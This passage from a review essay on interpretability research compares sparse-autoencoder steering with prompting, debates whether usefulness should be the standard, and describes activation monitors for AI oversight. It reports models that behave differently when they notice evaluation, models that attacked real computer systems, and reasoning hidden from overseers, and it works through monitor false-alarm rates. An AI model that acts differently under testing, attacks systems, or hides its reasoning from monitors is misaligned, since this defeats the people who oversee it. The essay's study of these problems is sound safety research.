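When the goal is to change a model's behaviour, the relevant baseline is the best result a developer could get without the explanation. AxBench, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, compares ways of making a model include a chosen concept in its answers. Orgad and colleagues cite its finding that prompting and fine-tuning often outperform interpretability methods. Even with the best filter for choosing features, described earlier, SAE steering scored only about half as high as prompting.

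Steering is still useful when prompting doesn't work. For example, telling a model that it isn't being tested may make it more suspicious, but developers can suppress the relevant directions without telling it anything.

Steering doesn't require an SAE either. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that steering with a model's own neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. They generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

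Nanda draws a similar distinction in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team at Google DeepMind. The team found SAEs useful for generating hypotheses when it did not know what was happening in a model. When it already knew which concept it wanted to detect or change, simple classifiers and steering vectors worked better. A benchmark that specifies the concept in advance therefore tests SAEs on the kind of task where they are less useful.

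### Whether usefulness should be the standard

Orgad and colleagues count an insight as actionable only if it leads to decisions people would not otherwise have made, and they want researchers to judge their work by this standard. In their checklist, they ask researchers to choose a problem and an audience, propose an action, carry it out themselves, and test it on large models with realistic data. A successful method should beat prompting and fine-tuning, work across different settings and random seeds, leave the model's other abilities intact, and provide explanations that its audience finds useful.

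These criteria cover much of what a developer needs to know, including side effects, but not how to choose between a repair that works better and one that does less damage. A scoring rule would require the developer to decide how much weight to give effectiveness and damage.

Orgad and colleagues blame the lack of practical results partly on incentives, because conferences accept papers for new methods alone and may dismiss applications as mere engineering. Even at a 2025 workshop devoted to actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions were judged insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer. Orgad and colleagues don't think every study has to lead to an action, though. Some early work described a model's MLPs as key-value memories without recommending any change, and it later helped inspire methods for editing facts.

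Nanda, Engels and colleagues tie their research to practical goals by choosing a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, then a measurable task on today's models that stands in for it. Their experience with SAEs persuaded them to work this way. For much of 2024 they tried to improve how accurately SAEs rebuild a model's activity, without learning whether this made the SAEs more useful. They learned more when they turned to practical tasks. For example, they had predicted that classifiers built from a few SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

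Their leading example of useful work is Anthropic's suppression of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nanda credits a very simple method, subtracting the difference in activity between two prompts, and contrasts it with the ambition to understand a model completely. However, ten of the 14 directions Anthropic suppressed were SAE features, which came from that more ambitious programme. The study improved the release decision only if a different result would have changed whether Anthropic released the model, or on what terms. Either way, it may have improved later decisions about training data.

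*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) responds to Nanda with the story of Galileo's telescope. In 1600, the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, were making lenses for spectacles. Galileo used Murano glass to improve the telescope, and Venice's senators doubled his salary because the instrument let them see ships long before they were visible to the naked eye. He then pointed it at the sky, where it had no practical use, and found evidence that the Earth is one planet among others. Bau thinks AI offers a similar opportunity, because researchers can take apart a second example of intelligence and ask what thinking is.

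Galileo's story doesn't show how often curiosity leads to a discovery, since people forget those who looked and found nothing. A reader also objected that Galileo hoped to settle a great question of his time and was not idly curious. Bau agreed and revised the text. This brings him closer to Nanda, who also encourages researchers to follow their curiosity, but usually for about two weeks before they look for a task that tests whether they have found something true and useful. They still disagree about how soon researchers must prove a discovery's worth. A commenter on the post by Nanda and colleagues doubts that Newton or Darwin could have passed such a test, while another replies that most progress comes from modest steps.

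ROME can support either side. Bau, who worked on it, lists it among studies that ask scientific questions about how models work, while Orgad and colleagues list it among those with concrete, well-tested actions. ROME is also a problem for their argument that successful applications are evidence that an insight reflects how a model really works. Its edits succeeded, but Hase and colleagues later found that causal tracing, which had motivated the choice of layers to edit, hardly predicted where an edit would work. A useful method can therefore rest on a misleading explanation, so researchers have to test the explanation separately.

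Hullman agrees that interpretability needs practical tests but thinks both proposals leave "concrete task" too vague. If SAE features fail to help an auditor, the features may be poor, the task may be too hard, or the auditor may have misunderstood the goal. Researchers can tell these causes apart only if they specify the whole decision problem and calculate the best possible score. Hullman acknowledges that someone still has to choose which problem to study.

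Decision theory is harder to apply when an explanation reveals a possibility nobody had considered. Before OpenAI's investigation, a list of possible causes for the goblins might well have omitted a reward for a nerdy personality. Researchers could not have assigned it a probability or calculated the value of finding it until after the investigation. According to Nanda, SAEs are best at suggesting such possibilities, so a standard based only on decisions defined in advance would undervalue them.

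Developers increasingly need explanations to help them make decisions they already face. Lindsey says Anthropic recently changed its priorities partly because models have misbehaved in notable ways, including by attacking real computer systems, and investigators want to know what a model was representing internally when it acted. Another reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so developers can learn less from reading their output. Anthropic is therefore working on monitors that read internal activity, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise. Its team doesn't yet consider these monitors reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

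An auditor looking for rare violations needs a monitor with a very low false-alarm rate. Suppose one transcript in 10,000 contains a serious violation, and a monitor has the 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity of the stronger signal. It would flag about 1,000 of every 10,000 transcripts, and only about one in 1,250 of those flagged would contain a violation. Having a person read every flagged transcript is worthwhile only if catching one violation justifies reading about 1,250 transcripts. If the monitor flagged 0.1% of harmless transcripts instead of 10%, a person would have to read only about 11 in 10,000, and about one in 14 of those would contain a violation.
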